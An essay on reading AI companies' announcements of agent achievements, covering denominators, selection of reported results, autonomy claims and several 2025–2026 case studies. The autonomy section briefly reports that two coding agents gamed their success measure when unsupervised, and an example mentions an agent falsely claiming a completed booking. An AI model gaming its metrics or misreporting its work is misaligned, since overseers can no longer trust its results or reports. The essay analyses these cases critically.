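# How to read company announcements of what AI agents have done

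## What an announcement about an AI agent asserts

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software. Companies that build agents regularly announce what their agents have done, such as proving a theorem, finding a flaw in a widely used program, writing a compiler or running a small shop. People outside the companies rely on these announcements because they rarely have another way to learn about the newest systems, and they often draw opposite conclusions from the same text. Much of that disagreement is avoidable, because it arises when one sentence contains four or five different claims and the company has supplied evidence for only one or two of them, as is often the case.

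A model by itself only produces output. The software, prompts and tools that turn it into an agent are called the scaffold, or often the harness. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any test of an agent as a test of the model and scaffold together. In separate work on coding sessions that last for hours, Anthropic engineers divided the job among a planner, a generator and an evaluator, and reported that such design choices substantially affect how well agents do.

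A run is one execution of an agent on a task, from receiving its instructions to stopping. An attempt is one chance to succeed at the task, and may consist of one or more runs. In January 2026, Wilson Lin of the software company Cursor had hundreds of agents work for a week on a single web browser. If the question is whether agents can build a browser, this was one attempt made up of hundreds of runs. A company that reports how many times it "tried" needs to say whether it counted runs or attempts.

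### The forms an announcement takes

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) surveys ten prominent projects from February 2025 to March 2026 in which someone gave an agent a long, difficult task and described what happened. Most of the descriptions appeared on a company's or institute's blog, and two appeared on the social network X. Often the only write-up came from the people who had run the experiment.

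Three other forms are common. A preprint is a research paper posted before peer review. A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model and its own tests of it. For OpenAI's December 2025 system card for its coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, the company built one set of safety tests around conversations that its earlier models had handled badly, and it warned that the resulting error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". A reader who missed the warning could mistake the results of deliberately hard tests for error rates in everyday use. The third form is the securities filing, which has appeared as AI companies have begun to go public. One example is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26. US law makes a company liable for material misstatements in a registration statement, so it takes a greater legal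 risk there than in a post on X.

No single ranking of these forms holds for every claim. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) judges evidence by the particular claim it supports, not by the type of document. By that standard, a company's preview or system card is decent evidence that a system exists, of how its makers designed it and of which failures they admit to. It is typically weak on independent replication, complete denominators (the number of attempts, tasks or candidates from which the reported successes came) and fair comparison. Readers also can't count on a common standard to fill these gaps. When NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on a draft guide to automated testing in early 2026, its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

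### Five claims in one sentence

Suppose a company posts a typical announcement: "Our agent fixed 40 production bugs over a weekend with minimal supervision." "Fixed" is an existence claim, that the agent did something at least once. "40" sounds like a rate claim, that the agent succeeds at this kind of task with a certain frequency. "Over a weekend" suggests a comparison with how long engineers would need, and "with minimal supervision" is a claim of autonomy. "Production" means live software that people use, so it suggests that the work had effects outside a test.

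The company could be right about any of these claims and wrong about the others, so a single verdict on the announcement would be close to useless. *Auditing Discovery Claims* (2026), which proposes an audit for agents that do science, therefore has the auditor report six separate findings. A single pass mark is too easy to reach, because an agent can pass by getting lucky on one target.

**Existence.** To check a claim that the agent fixed a bug, a reader needs the bug, the agent's change, and a verifier, which is the person, test, instrument or program that decides whether a result is correct. The agent's own report is not enough. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a flight-booking agent ends by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. The claim is false if the bug is still there or a human wrote the fix, but it remains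 true even if the agent fails on the next thousand bugs.

An existence claim doesn't need a denominator, because one real fix stays real however many failures preceded it. But this holds only to the extent that the verifier is reliable. Suppose the agent produced 4,000 candidate fixes, nearly all of them worthless, and the tests wrongly pass 1% of worthless fixes. The company should then expect about 40 false successes, enough to account for its entire headline number. If the verifier almost never erred, as with a program that checks formal proofs line by line, the 4,000 would hardly matter. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) finds a related asymmetry in safety testing: one reproduced finding can be strong evidence if the procedure rarely raises false alarms, but a null result on a rare event is very weak evidence, however many trials were run.

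A claim about an agent's success rate needs a denominator. Forty fixes out of 50 bugs is 80%, while forty out of 4,000 is 1%. A reader also needs to know how uncertain the figure is and what kind of bugs the 50 were, because a rate applies only to that kind of task. If the 50 were a random sample of the company's bugs, 40 successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 67% to 89%. According to ExecutiveGov, the NIST draft recommends that evaluators publish such intervals and keep their claims within the scope of the test. Clearly worse results on a fresh sample of the same kind of bug would refute the claim.

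Even an accurate success rate can mislead readers if it doesn't measure the kind of reliability they need. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. That matters to someone whose customers see every attempt, but less to someone who can discard failed attempts and needs only one success.

The word "can" may mean that an agent has done something at least once or that it does it reliably. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a definition from philosophy, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed whenever it "tried". It adds that a failure does not prove the capability is absent, since something else may have interfered. Under that definition, "our agent can fix production bugs" means that the agent would fix them reliably, which one fixed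 bug does not establish, although one is enough to justify the claim in ordinary speech. Readers who argue over whether an agent "can" do something are often disagreeing about which meaning applies.

A claim that an agent found bugs "over a weekend" is informative only if the reader knows roughly how long the work would otherwise take. That requires a comparison with an alternative, such as engineers, an older model or an ordinary bug-finding tool, working on the same bugs with similar money and time. Zhu and Cai attribute every result to a combination of model, scaffold, environment and the user who delegates the work. If two of these change at once, nobody can tell which made the difference. Zhu and Cai also cite experiments with equal amounts of computation that cast doubt on some reported gains from teams of agents, since those gains may have come from extra computation.

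The price of a job can mislead in the same way. In February 2026 an engineer at the internet company Cloudflare used an agent to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for websites, and reported covering 94% of its interface for about $1,100. Kapoor and colleagues point out that Next.js already had test suites, and that Vite, a human-built tool underneath the new version, supplied much of the functionality, so the $1,100 paid only for the rest. A claim that an agent did better than an alternative is wrong if the alternative does as well on equal terms.

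**Autonomy.** To judge an agent's autonomy, a reader needs to know what humans did, when and why. An intervention is anything a human does during a run that changes what the agent does next. In five of the ten projects surveyed by Kapoor and colleagues, humans only set things up. They monitored the agents in two and collaborated with them in two. A company could say that either a setup-only project or a monitored one had "minimal supervision". The tenth project mixed these conditions, and it shows how much human involvement can affect the result. Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents to train a model to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed and gamed the success measure when left alone, but one succeeded when a human guided it.

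"The agent did it alone" is a claim about every step. Unlike an existence claim, which one example can prove, it needs a record of the whole run to support it, and one documented intervention refutes it. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar claim, a firm's statement that a person approves every email its agent sends outside. A single email without a valid approval contradicts the statement. If some of the records are missing and no exception has turned up, the right verdict is "undecidable". *Record Sufficiency* (2026) draws on another of their results, that a log written only by the audited party cannot establish that nothing is missing from it. Zhao and colleagues also require anyone making a claim to fix the rule for deciding it in advance. "Minimal supervision" does not meet this requirement because it sets no threshold, so no number of interventions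 would clearly refute it.

**Consequence.** *When Does an Added Planning Capability Create Operational Value?* (2026) lists four things to observe before crediting a new capability with a benefit: it was present, it had an occasion to act, it changed what happened, and the change served the purpose. For a bug fix, this means the fix is in the live software, users reach the repaired code, the program now behaves differently, and somebody is better off. A claim of benefit fails if the company later withdraws the fix or if nobody had ever run into the bug.

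In early 2026, people disagreed about what a compiler written by AI agents had shown. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions, for about $20,000. It passed 99% of a standard stress test and compiled the Linux kernel, but the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those from the established compiler GCC with GCC's optimizations switched off. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics saw a compiler no professional would ship. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the project had not made clear what it was measuring. Agents can work productively on a well-specified task for two weeks, as the enthusiasts believed, but the compiler did fall short of production standards.

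Back to the fictional weekend. Even a reader who trusts the company completely could not answer the following from its sentence:

- Does "fixed" mean that an engineer accepted the change, that the tests passed, or that the agent closed the ticket?
- How many bugs did the agent work on, and how many of its changes did engineers reject or later undo?
- Who picked the bugs, and did they pick them before or after seeing which ones the agent could handle?
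- Was this the first weekend the company tried, or the best of several?
- Did the 40 bugs have 40 causes, or did one change settle a dozen duplicate reports?
- What did the computing cost, and how many days went into preparing the scaffold beforehand?
- Did someone on call answer the agent's questions, restart it or point it to the right file?
- How many users had met these bugs, and did the fixes introduce new ones?

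The company presumably knows most of the answers, and they would fit in a paragraph.

### What a single success is worth

Kapoor and 17 co-authors argue that a claim about an agent can be more than marketing even without a measured rate. They defend what they call open-world evaluations, in which an agent works on one or a few long, messy tasks. Humans may help it past incidental obstacles, and researchers study the logs closely instead of computing a score.

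They first argue that a benchmark, a large set of automatically graded tasks, can understate an agent's ability. An agent able to do the task may still fail because it meets a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out bots), exceeds a limit on requests or gets stuck on a badly made button. These failures lower its score but show little about the skill being tested. Anthropic similarly warns in its guide that when a leading model scores zero over many attempts, the task is usually broken. Large samples are also impractical for the hardest tasks. Nobody will repeat a $20,000 compiler project hundreds of times, or even the authors' own test, in which an agent published an app on Apple's App Store for about $1,000.

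They also argue that large samples are necessary only for measuring average performance. Finding the frontier requires looking at best-case performance, meaning what an agent can accomplish with ample resources and no incidental obstacles. They call this the upper bound. The term can be confusing, because a single success establishes a lower bound on best-case performance, and the agent might do more with a bigger budget or a better scaffold.

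What an AI agent can do today only at high cost and under favorable conditions may soon be widespread, and a well-documented success gives governments and companies a chance to prepare before that happens. An average over hundreds of cheap attempts could fail to reveal the capability at all.

The argument seems right for existence claims, and it answers the objection that a sample of one proves nothing. It does not extend to the other four, as the paper largely acknowledges. Other groups can rarely reproduce such a run exactly. Nobody can use a single run to rank agents, because results may vary more between two runs of the same agent than between two agents. Allowing human help makes it less clear what counts as success, so without careful records a headline can overstate what the agent did alone. If the chance of success is low, one success reveals little about a typical attempt. And an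 agent with internet access may have looked up a solution to the exact task, in which case even the existence claim is narrower than it seems.

The early warning is also less precise than it sounds, because "soon" is a forecast and a single success doesn't show how quickly agents will become reliable. Kapoor and colleagues cite research by several of their own group which found that agents' reliability was improving much more slowly than their average accuracy. Routine success could therefore come long after the first success, though an early warning is supposed to give people time.

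Their argument covers only documented successes. They count a deployment as an evaluation when someone has described the agent's role systematically and in public. The 40 bugs would not qualify as announced, but one of them might if the company published the faulty code, the agent's change, the log of the run and a record of each time a human stepped in.

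## How many attempts were made

A success rate depends on its denominator, and a company usually has several to choose from. Suppose it gives its agents 200 problems and makes five attempts at each. In every attempt, ten agents work in parallel, and each writes three candidate answers. That makes 1,000 attempts, 10,000 agent runs and 30,000 candidates. If 20 candidates are correct, each for a different problem, the agents solved 10% of the problems, 2% of the attempts succeeded and about 0.07% of the candidates were correct.

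All three percentages are accurate. A customer who would pay for the same five attempts cares about the 10%. Someone who has to check the candidates by hand cares more about the 0.07%, because only one in 1,500 is correct.

Attempts can also be counted by the computing used, which is often the most informative unit because a company can make a single attempt as large as it likes. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) links to a report of 10,000 OpenAI agents working for 88 hours on one mathematics problem, which would count as only one task. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), which describes the research group's tests of AI on open mathematics problems, gives both the number and the size of attempts: four runs per problem, each with an output limit of one million tokens (the word fragments a model writes in).

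Costs can be ambiguous too. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of the tokens needed to solve "these problems" at roughly $2,000. That reads like a total for all ten, but the software developer Simon Willison (2026) took it as the cost of each, which would make the total ten times higher. More seriously, Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent money on without finding a solution.

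### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p, and the chance that N independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p = 1% and N = 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Anyone who tries 100 times will therefore probably have a success to report, even with an agent that fails 99 times out of 100. With 299 attempts, the chance is above 95%. The same applies to attempts at different tasks. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of solving each of 4,000 problems, it has a 98% chance of solving at least one.

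The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but repeated attempts at one task often aren't. An agent that lacks the key idea for a proof will probably lack it the next time too. In the extreme case, an agent always solves 1% of tasks and never solves the rest. Its average success rate per attempt is 1%, but 100 attempts at a randomly chosen task still have only a 1% chance of success. Most agents presumably fall somewhere between this case and full independence, so putting an average success rate into the formula tends to overstate how much repetition helps on a single task. Repetition also helps little unless someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Checking with a program is cheap, but some results need expensive laboratory tests.

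If an agent has a chance p of succeeding on each independent try, its chance of succeeding on all k tries is p^k. Researchers call this measure pass^k, and use pass@k for the chance of succeeding at least once in k tries. The names are easy to confuse, but pass@k rises as k grows, while pass^k falls. For an agent with a 50% chance on each try, ten tries give a pass@10 of 99.9% and a pass^10 of 0.1%. At 90% per try, pass@10 is practically 100% and pass^10 is 35%.

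A company that publishes both numbers also shows how its agent's failures are distributed across tasks. An average of 50% could mean that the agent has an even chance on every task, which produces the large gap above. It could also mean that the agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, which makes both measures 50% for any k. The second agent is much easier to plan around, because a user can learn which tasks to give it.

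### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a collection of results from an unreleased model. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, counted 722 manuscripts organized into 372 problem families. This time OpenAI also disclosed how many problems it had tried, which TechSpot reports as about 4,000.

Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3%. Dividing 722 by 4,000 gives 18%, but that figure is meaningless because several manuscripts can belong to one problem. For example, *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists 73 papers in 40 families in the part of the collection on theoretical computer science.

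Even the 9.3% figure is generous, because it counts some partial results among the 372 successes. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. It also reports that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. These percentages give the following approximate rates.

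| What counts as a success | Number | Share of about 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution or a solved special case | about 335 | 8.4% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A result, full or partial, with a complete machine-checked proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

The last row is a cautious minimum, because a proof without a Lean version may still be correct. But OpenAI warned in the collection's documentation, which Fortnow quotes, that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

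OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It recorded the withdrawals on October 7 in the collection's public revision history. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended. By October 10, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 more manuscripts that had needed repairs, which they considered normal for mathematics at this level.

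Three of the 722 manuscripts, or 0.4%, had been withdrawn. Even if each was the only paper on its problem, the overall rate would fall only from 9.3% to 9.2%. Readers had had only a few days to look for mistakes, so more could be withdrawn. But if half of the results without a complete Lean proof turned out to be wrong, about 264 would still be left, or 6.6% of the problems.

There is a precedent for halving the count. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) describes a collaboration that began in July 2026, in which OpenAI tried its internal models on open problems collected by mathematicians. OpenAI returned proposed solutions to 21 of them, and the mathematicians considered ten genuine. Those were proposals sent to the people who had set the problems, whereas OpenAI had prepared the October results for publication, so halving the unformalized ones is probably too harsh. The mathematicians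 also gave OpenAI's public model GPT-6 Astra two hours per problem on the same set, and none of its solutions passed both of their automatic checks. A success rate on a list of problems therefore applies only to the model, scaffold and budget that produced it.

According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI said that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This rules out large teams of agents for most of the results, but not repeated attempts. If OpenAI posed a problem ten times and the model solved it once, that solution would also have come from a single prompt. If OpenAI posed each of the 4,000 problems once, the average chance of success per attempt was 9.3%. If it posed each problem ten times and the attempts were independent, a chance of only about 1% per attempt would produce the same 372 results. Leech and colleagues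 note that OpenAI released its prompts, along with short summaries of the model's attempts, for just ten results.

The average result took about three hours of the computing that an ordinary ChatGPT Pro user gets, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. But there were almost 11 problems for every result. If the unsuccessful problems took as much computing as the successful ones, the total per result was about 32 hours, or between $1,000 and $11,000, which is still very cheap for research mathematics. OpenAI stated that one of the most important results, a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours.

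They also contrast the 9.3% with a rate of 45% that OpenAI had given in an earlier announcement. They offer no explanation for the drop, and the two percentages can't supply one. Several differences could account for it without any change in the model:

- The earlier list may have been shorter or easier. The same 372 results would be 45% of a list of about 830 problems, so leaving out the 3,170 least promising ones would be enough.
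- OpenAI may have tried harder on each problem. With a 9.3% chance per attempt, six independent attempts at each problem would solve 44% of them.
- The earlier figure may have counted more kinds of partial progress as success.

The difference between 45% and 9.3% does not show that the model became worse at mathematics, and 45% is not a reliable estimate of how often it would solve the open problems a mathematician brings.

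### Anthropic's 1,440 proteins

Success is easier to settle in protein design than in mathematics because a laboratory can measure it, but most of the questions about the number of attempts remain. In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* announced that two of its models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, had designed binders against 14 of 15 targets. A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target protein, and many drugs begin to work by attaching to a protein in this way. Two outside laboratories made and tested the designs. One of them, Adaptyv, gives the same totals as Anthropic, with 354 of 1,320 designs binding, a hit rate of 26.8%.

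Anthropic also released models of 1,440 designs, 120 more than the announced denominator. The technical report by Shanehsazzadeh (2026), *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, contains enough detail to reconstruct both numbers. In each campaign the agent delivered 30 designs per target:

- Each of the two models worked on 14 targets at once, which gave 2 × 14 × 30 = 840 designs.
- Mythos Preview then worked on all 16 targets separately, which gave 480.
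- Opus 4.8 worked separately on three targets, which gave 90.
- Anthropic ordered a supplementary 30 designs against one target, TNFα, from those Opus 4.8 had already generated.

These add up to 1,440. Four of the sets of 30 were against the sixteenth target, a protein called mature GDF-8. In the tests, the protein clumped together and stuck to the instruments' surfaces, so neither laboratory could tell whether anything had bound to it. Anthropic excluded those 120 designs and explained why in a footnote to its announcement.

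If all 120 excluded designs count as failures, the hit rate falls from 26.8% to 24.6%, and the agents succeeded on 14 of 16 targets instead of 14 of 15. The main analysis of a clinical trial usually counts every enrolled patient for a similar reason, to stop researchers from improving a result by dropping inconvenient cases. The exclusion looks justified here, because the fault lay with the target and would have spoiled the measurement of any design. It also barely changes the results. Anthropic was stricter about designs that the laboratory tried and failed to produce, which it counted as failures unless the other laboratory found that they bound.

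The 26.8% is a rate per delivered design, and the agents generated many more candidates than they delivered. Their instructions required at least 50 protein backbones (the basic shapes on which a design is built) from each of seven software tools, or at least 350 per target. The agents scored these on a computer and picked 30 designs. Nobody tested the rest, so the hit rate per generated candidate is unknown. That seems acceptable, since laboratory tests are the scarce resource. A laboratory that could test only one design per target would need the hit rate for top-ranked designs. In the three largest campaigns, the agent's top-ranked design bound its target in 20 of 41 cases, or 49%.

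The average also doesn't show how widely results varied between targets. For one target, 72 of 90 designs bound, but none of 90 did for MBP, a bacterial protein whose smooth surface gives binders little to attach to.

Zero successes in 90 tries can happen even when the chance of success is above zero. If each design has a chance p of binding and the designs are independent, all 90 fail with probability (1 − p)^90. This is 5% when p is about 3.3% and less for any larger p, so 3.3% is the upper 95% confidence limit. Dividing 3 by the number of failures gives almost the same answer, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. The result is clearly incompatible with the 27% that the agents achieved overall, but it is compatible with a rate of 2%, at which all 90 designs would fail about one time in six.

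But the designs were not independent. Many were variants of the same backbone, and if a backbone is wrong for a target, all its variants are likely to fail. Variants also tend to succeed together. On TNFα, all eight binders from one campaign came from a single backbone. Shanehsazzadeh acknowledges the problem and gives a second count that includes only the best-ranked design from each backbone, in which 200 of 809 bound. The overall hit rate hardly changes, at 24.7%, but the upper limit for MBP changes more. If the 90 MBP designs had the same mix of variants as the whole collection, they came from about 55 backbones, and treating each backbone as one try raises the limit from 3.3% to about 5%.

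The limit is much weaker for predicting whether another whole campaign against MBP would find a binder. Only three campaigns tried and none succeeded, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 63% per campaign, even if the three were independent.

### DeepMind's 700 Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom has collected in an online database. In December 2025 a team led by Google DeepMind gave an agent built on its Gemini model all 700 problems that the database then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports what happened at each stage, so readers can calculate a success rate using whichever definition of success they prefer.

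| Stage | Number | Share of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems given to the agent | 700 | 100% |
| Answers that the agent's own AI verifier considered possibly correct | 212 | 30% |
| Answers that human mathematicians could clearly grade as right or wrong | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct answers | 63 | 9.0% |
| Correct answers to the problem that Erdős intended | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new solutions to all or part of a problem | 4 | 0.6% |
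| Apparently new solutions to a whole problem | 2 | 0.3% |

Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers solved a version of the problem that Erdős hadn't meant, often a trivial one. Of the other 13, five pointed to a solution already in print, four were solutions that the agent had apparently found by itself but that humans had published before, and four were new. If DeepMind had announced only the 63, it could have reported a 9% success rate on open problems without saying anything false, though that is about 16 times the rate for new solutions.

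The percentage here also depends on the denominator. Thirteen is 6.5% of the 200 answers that humans graded but 1.9% of the 700 problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) objects to calling even 13 out of 700 a rate of successful proof. The 13 include both new solutions and old ones that the agent located, and the 700 are problems that a database listed as open, though mathematicians had already solved some of them.

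The number of correct answers and the number of new solutions are both uncertain. Humans did not grade the 488 answers that the AI verifier did not pass, because the team lacked the experts. Any correct answers among them went unnoticed, which would make the published rates too low. The number of new solutions fell from nine to four as people searched the literature, though *From Solvers to Research* still gives it as five. Feng and colleagues warn that someone may still find earlier versions of the remaining four.

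A strict reader could say that the agent's success on problem 1051, which the team considers its most interesting result, took two attempts. Five mathematicians graded the original solution. Four accepted it and one did not, because it cited a standard theorem too loosely. They could not agree, so the paper prints a solution from a second run instead and discloses the switch.

Feng and colleagues published all these figures on the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao. They argue that evidence for AI "accelerating science" usually consists of successes and leaves out the hours people spent checking wrong answers or searching for earlier proofs. In their project, the longest step was checking whether a solution was new and answered the intended question.

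The success rates are out of date. *Bolzano* (2026) describes a later system that used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 1,600 open problems from recent papers in combinatorics and algorithms. It produced 250 promising answers and an estimated 90 solutions (5.6% of the problems). *OpenProblemBench* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 82 open problems in the theoretical sciences, and AI judges accepted 9 to 15 of its solutions (11% to 18%). By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting that agents were solving several of Erdős's problems a month.

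The 5.6% and 0.6% rates come from different lists of problems, so dividing one by the other doesn't show that AI became nine times better at mathematics. *Bolzano* reports that with the same model and the same four rounds of work, the system solved only 4 of 420 problems from papers accepted at STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. That is 1%, less than a fifth of its estimated rate on the other list.

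## How the reported examples were chosen

Suppose two companies each have an agent try to fix bugs 100 times, and each agent succeeds 20 times. One company publishes ten attempts drawn at random, about two of which are successes. The other publishes its ten best attempts, all of which are successes. Both can truthfully say they made 100 attempts, but their announcements look very different because they used different selection rules to decide which results to report. A reader needs to know the selection rule as well as the number of attempts.

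### Where selection enters

A company has at least five opportunities to select:

- Which tasks the agent tries. Leaving out the least promising problems raises a success rate, which may help explain OpenAI's earlier figure of 45% on open mathematics problems.
- Which runs the company keeps. Engineers discard runs for good reasons, such as a crashed server, but they are more likely to go looking for a reason when a run has gone badly.
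- When a run stops. Imagine a worthless trading agent that wins or loses a dollar on each trade with equal chance. After 100 trades it has an 18% chance of being at least $10 ahead, but a 32% chance of having been $10 ahead at some point along the way. A company that can stop whenever it likes gets the 32%.
- Which measure the company reports. If two agents are equally good and a company compares them on ten unrelated measures, it has a 40% chance of finding at least one difference that passes the usual 5% test of statistical significance.
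- Which projects the company announces at all. Outsiders rarely hear about the agent that failed to write a compiler, just as doctors often don't hear about unpublished drug trials.

When a company publishes the total number of runs behind a result, that total usually covers one project. Readers can't tell from it whether the company dropped four other projects or looked at ten measures before choosing one.

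Developers often describe their selection of results too vaguely for an outsider to classify it. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) coded 24 automated research systems on several points, including whether the developers had disclosed how they selected results. Their coders agreed less often about selection than about whether the developers had released code and other materials. Developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but random seeds or records of the runs for only 38%. Without such records, outsiders can't tell which runs the developers discarded.

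### The best of many noisy scores

Reporting only the best result does little harm if a reliable verifier has checked it, as with a formal proof. Benchmark scores depend partly on luck, so the highest of several scores is likely to overstate the agent's ability.

To see how large this effect can be, suppose several systems are equally good and their scores differ only by random noise that follows a bell curve. Each score has about a 93.3% chance of falling below a point 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The chance that ten independent scores all fall below it is 0.933^10, or about 50%. The best of ten therefore has about an even chance of being more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and on average it is 1.54 above. The best of 100 is 2.51 above on average. The best score rises quickly over the first few extra tries and slowly after that.

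Suppose a company tests ten versions of an agent on a benchmark. Each has a true success rate of 60%, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of two percentage points. The best of the ten will score about 63% on average, and the best of 100 would score about 65%. A competitor that tests an agent with a true rate of 62% only once will lose to the best of the ten about two times in three. The simplest remedy is to test the winning version again and report only the new score, which will be 60% on average.

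In practice the versions usually differ in quality as well. If their true rates also vary with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten will score about 64.4 on average, while its true rate will be about 62.2, so half of the apparent gain is real. In general, if the true rates have standard deviation t and the noise has standard deviation s, the real share of the gain is t² / (t² + s²). Testing ten versions and keeping the best is therefore a sensible way to choose a product, but the best version's score is a poor estimate of its quality.

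Reporting the best of several tries can also be fair if the company says how many there were and gives its competitors the same number. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a study by the nonprofit evaluator METR, compared AI agents with human experts on seven research engineering tasks and openly used the best result from each side. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the humans, but with 32 hours the humans scored twice as high as the best agent. The study also disclosed that most of the agents' solutions scored close to zero, and that the agents did well by producing many solutions quickly, a few of them very good.

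### Meta's 27 private variants

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes produce ratings similar to those in chess. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these contests and found that the Arena let some companies test several unreleased models privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private variants in March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten between January and March. The paper discloses that many of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard.

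Their estimates of the benefit are inconsistent. They simulated a company that picks the best of several variants, and they report a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in their summary but about 50 points for 20 in their main text. Their small experiment on the real leaderboard is easier to interpret. They submitted the same model twice, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

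We can use the two identical submissions to estimate how much luck alone could contribute. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If this is the usual 95% margin, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high on average. That is enough to overtake several competitors, but it is much less than the simulated gain of 50 or 100 points, so most of that gain presumably comes from real differences between the variants.

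A defender of the leaderboard could therefore say that private testing mainly helps companies find the model users like best, and that this benefit is real. I think this is partly right, but Arena users are only some of the people who use these models.

When Singh and colleagues trained a model on data from the Arena, its win rate on a test that resembles the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. A company that picks the best of 27 variants by Arena score may likewise choose one that suits Arena voters, while a competitor with a single submission can't choose among scores. Outsiders don't know how much Meta gained, because the researchers had no access to the private scores. The researchers recommend that the Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each company to about three private variants at a time.

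### Sakana AI's 37 manuscripts

In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced that a paper written entirely by AI had passed peer review. Its system, The AI Scientist-v2, had produced the idea, run the experiments and written the text. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the team submitted what it considered the top three papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The team and the organizers had agreed on three to avoid overburdening the reviewers. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as planned.

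The system had written 37 papers, but the abstract of a talk at the workshop, also titled *The AI Scientist-v2*, describes the success as "one of its three AI-generated papers". A reader could easily conclude that the system had written only three.

| Submitted paper | Ideas generated | Experiments | Manuscripts | Passed review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A training method meant to help models combine known concepts | 25 (shared) | 8 | 24 | Yes |
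| Mislabeled training data | 25 (shared) | 6 | 7 | No |
| Detecting pests | 136 | 16 | 6 | No |
| Total | 161 | 30 | 37 | 1 of 3 |

At every stage, people selected which outputs to keep, looking for ideas that suited the workshop, experiments that ran without errors and tested the idea, and manuscripts with working citations and figures. In their technical report, *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) compare this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. They state that they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that survives review, not how often it would.

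The share of the system's papers that would have passed is therefore unknown. Reviewers passed one of the three papers they saw, but those three were not a random sample. The share could be higher than one in 37, because reviewers never saw the other 34, and some of the 23 rejected drafts on the successful idea may have been nearly as good.

Passing was also not very hard. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, according to Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. If three ordinary submissions each have an independent 70% chance, at least one will get in 97% of the time, and at most one will get in 22% of the time. The two rejections are therefore only weak evidence that the selected papers were worse than typical human ones. The team itself judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.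 Yamada and colleagues also found that about 57% of the test data in the successful paper overlapped with its training data, a flaw that selecting for coherence and presentation can miss.

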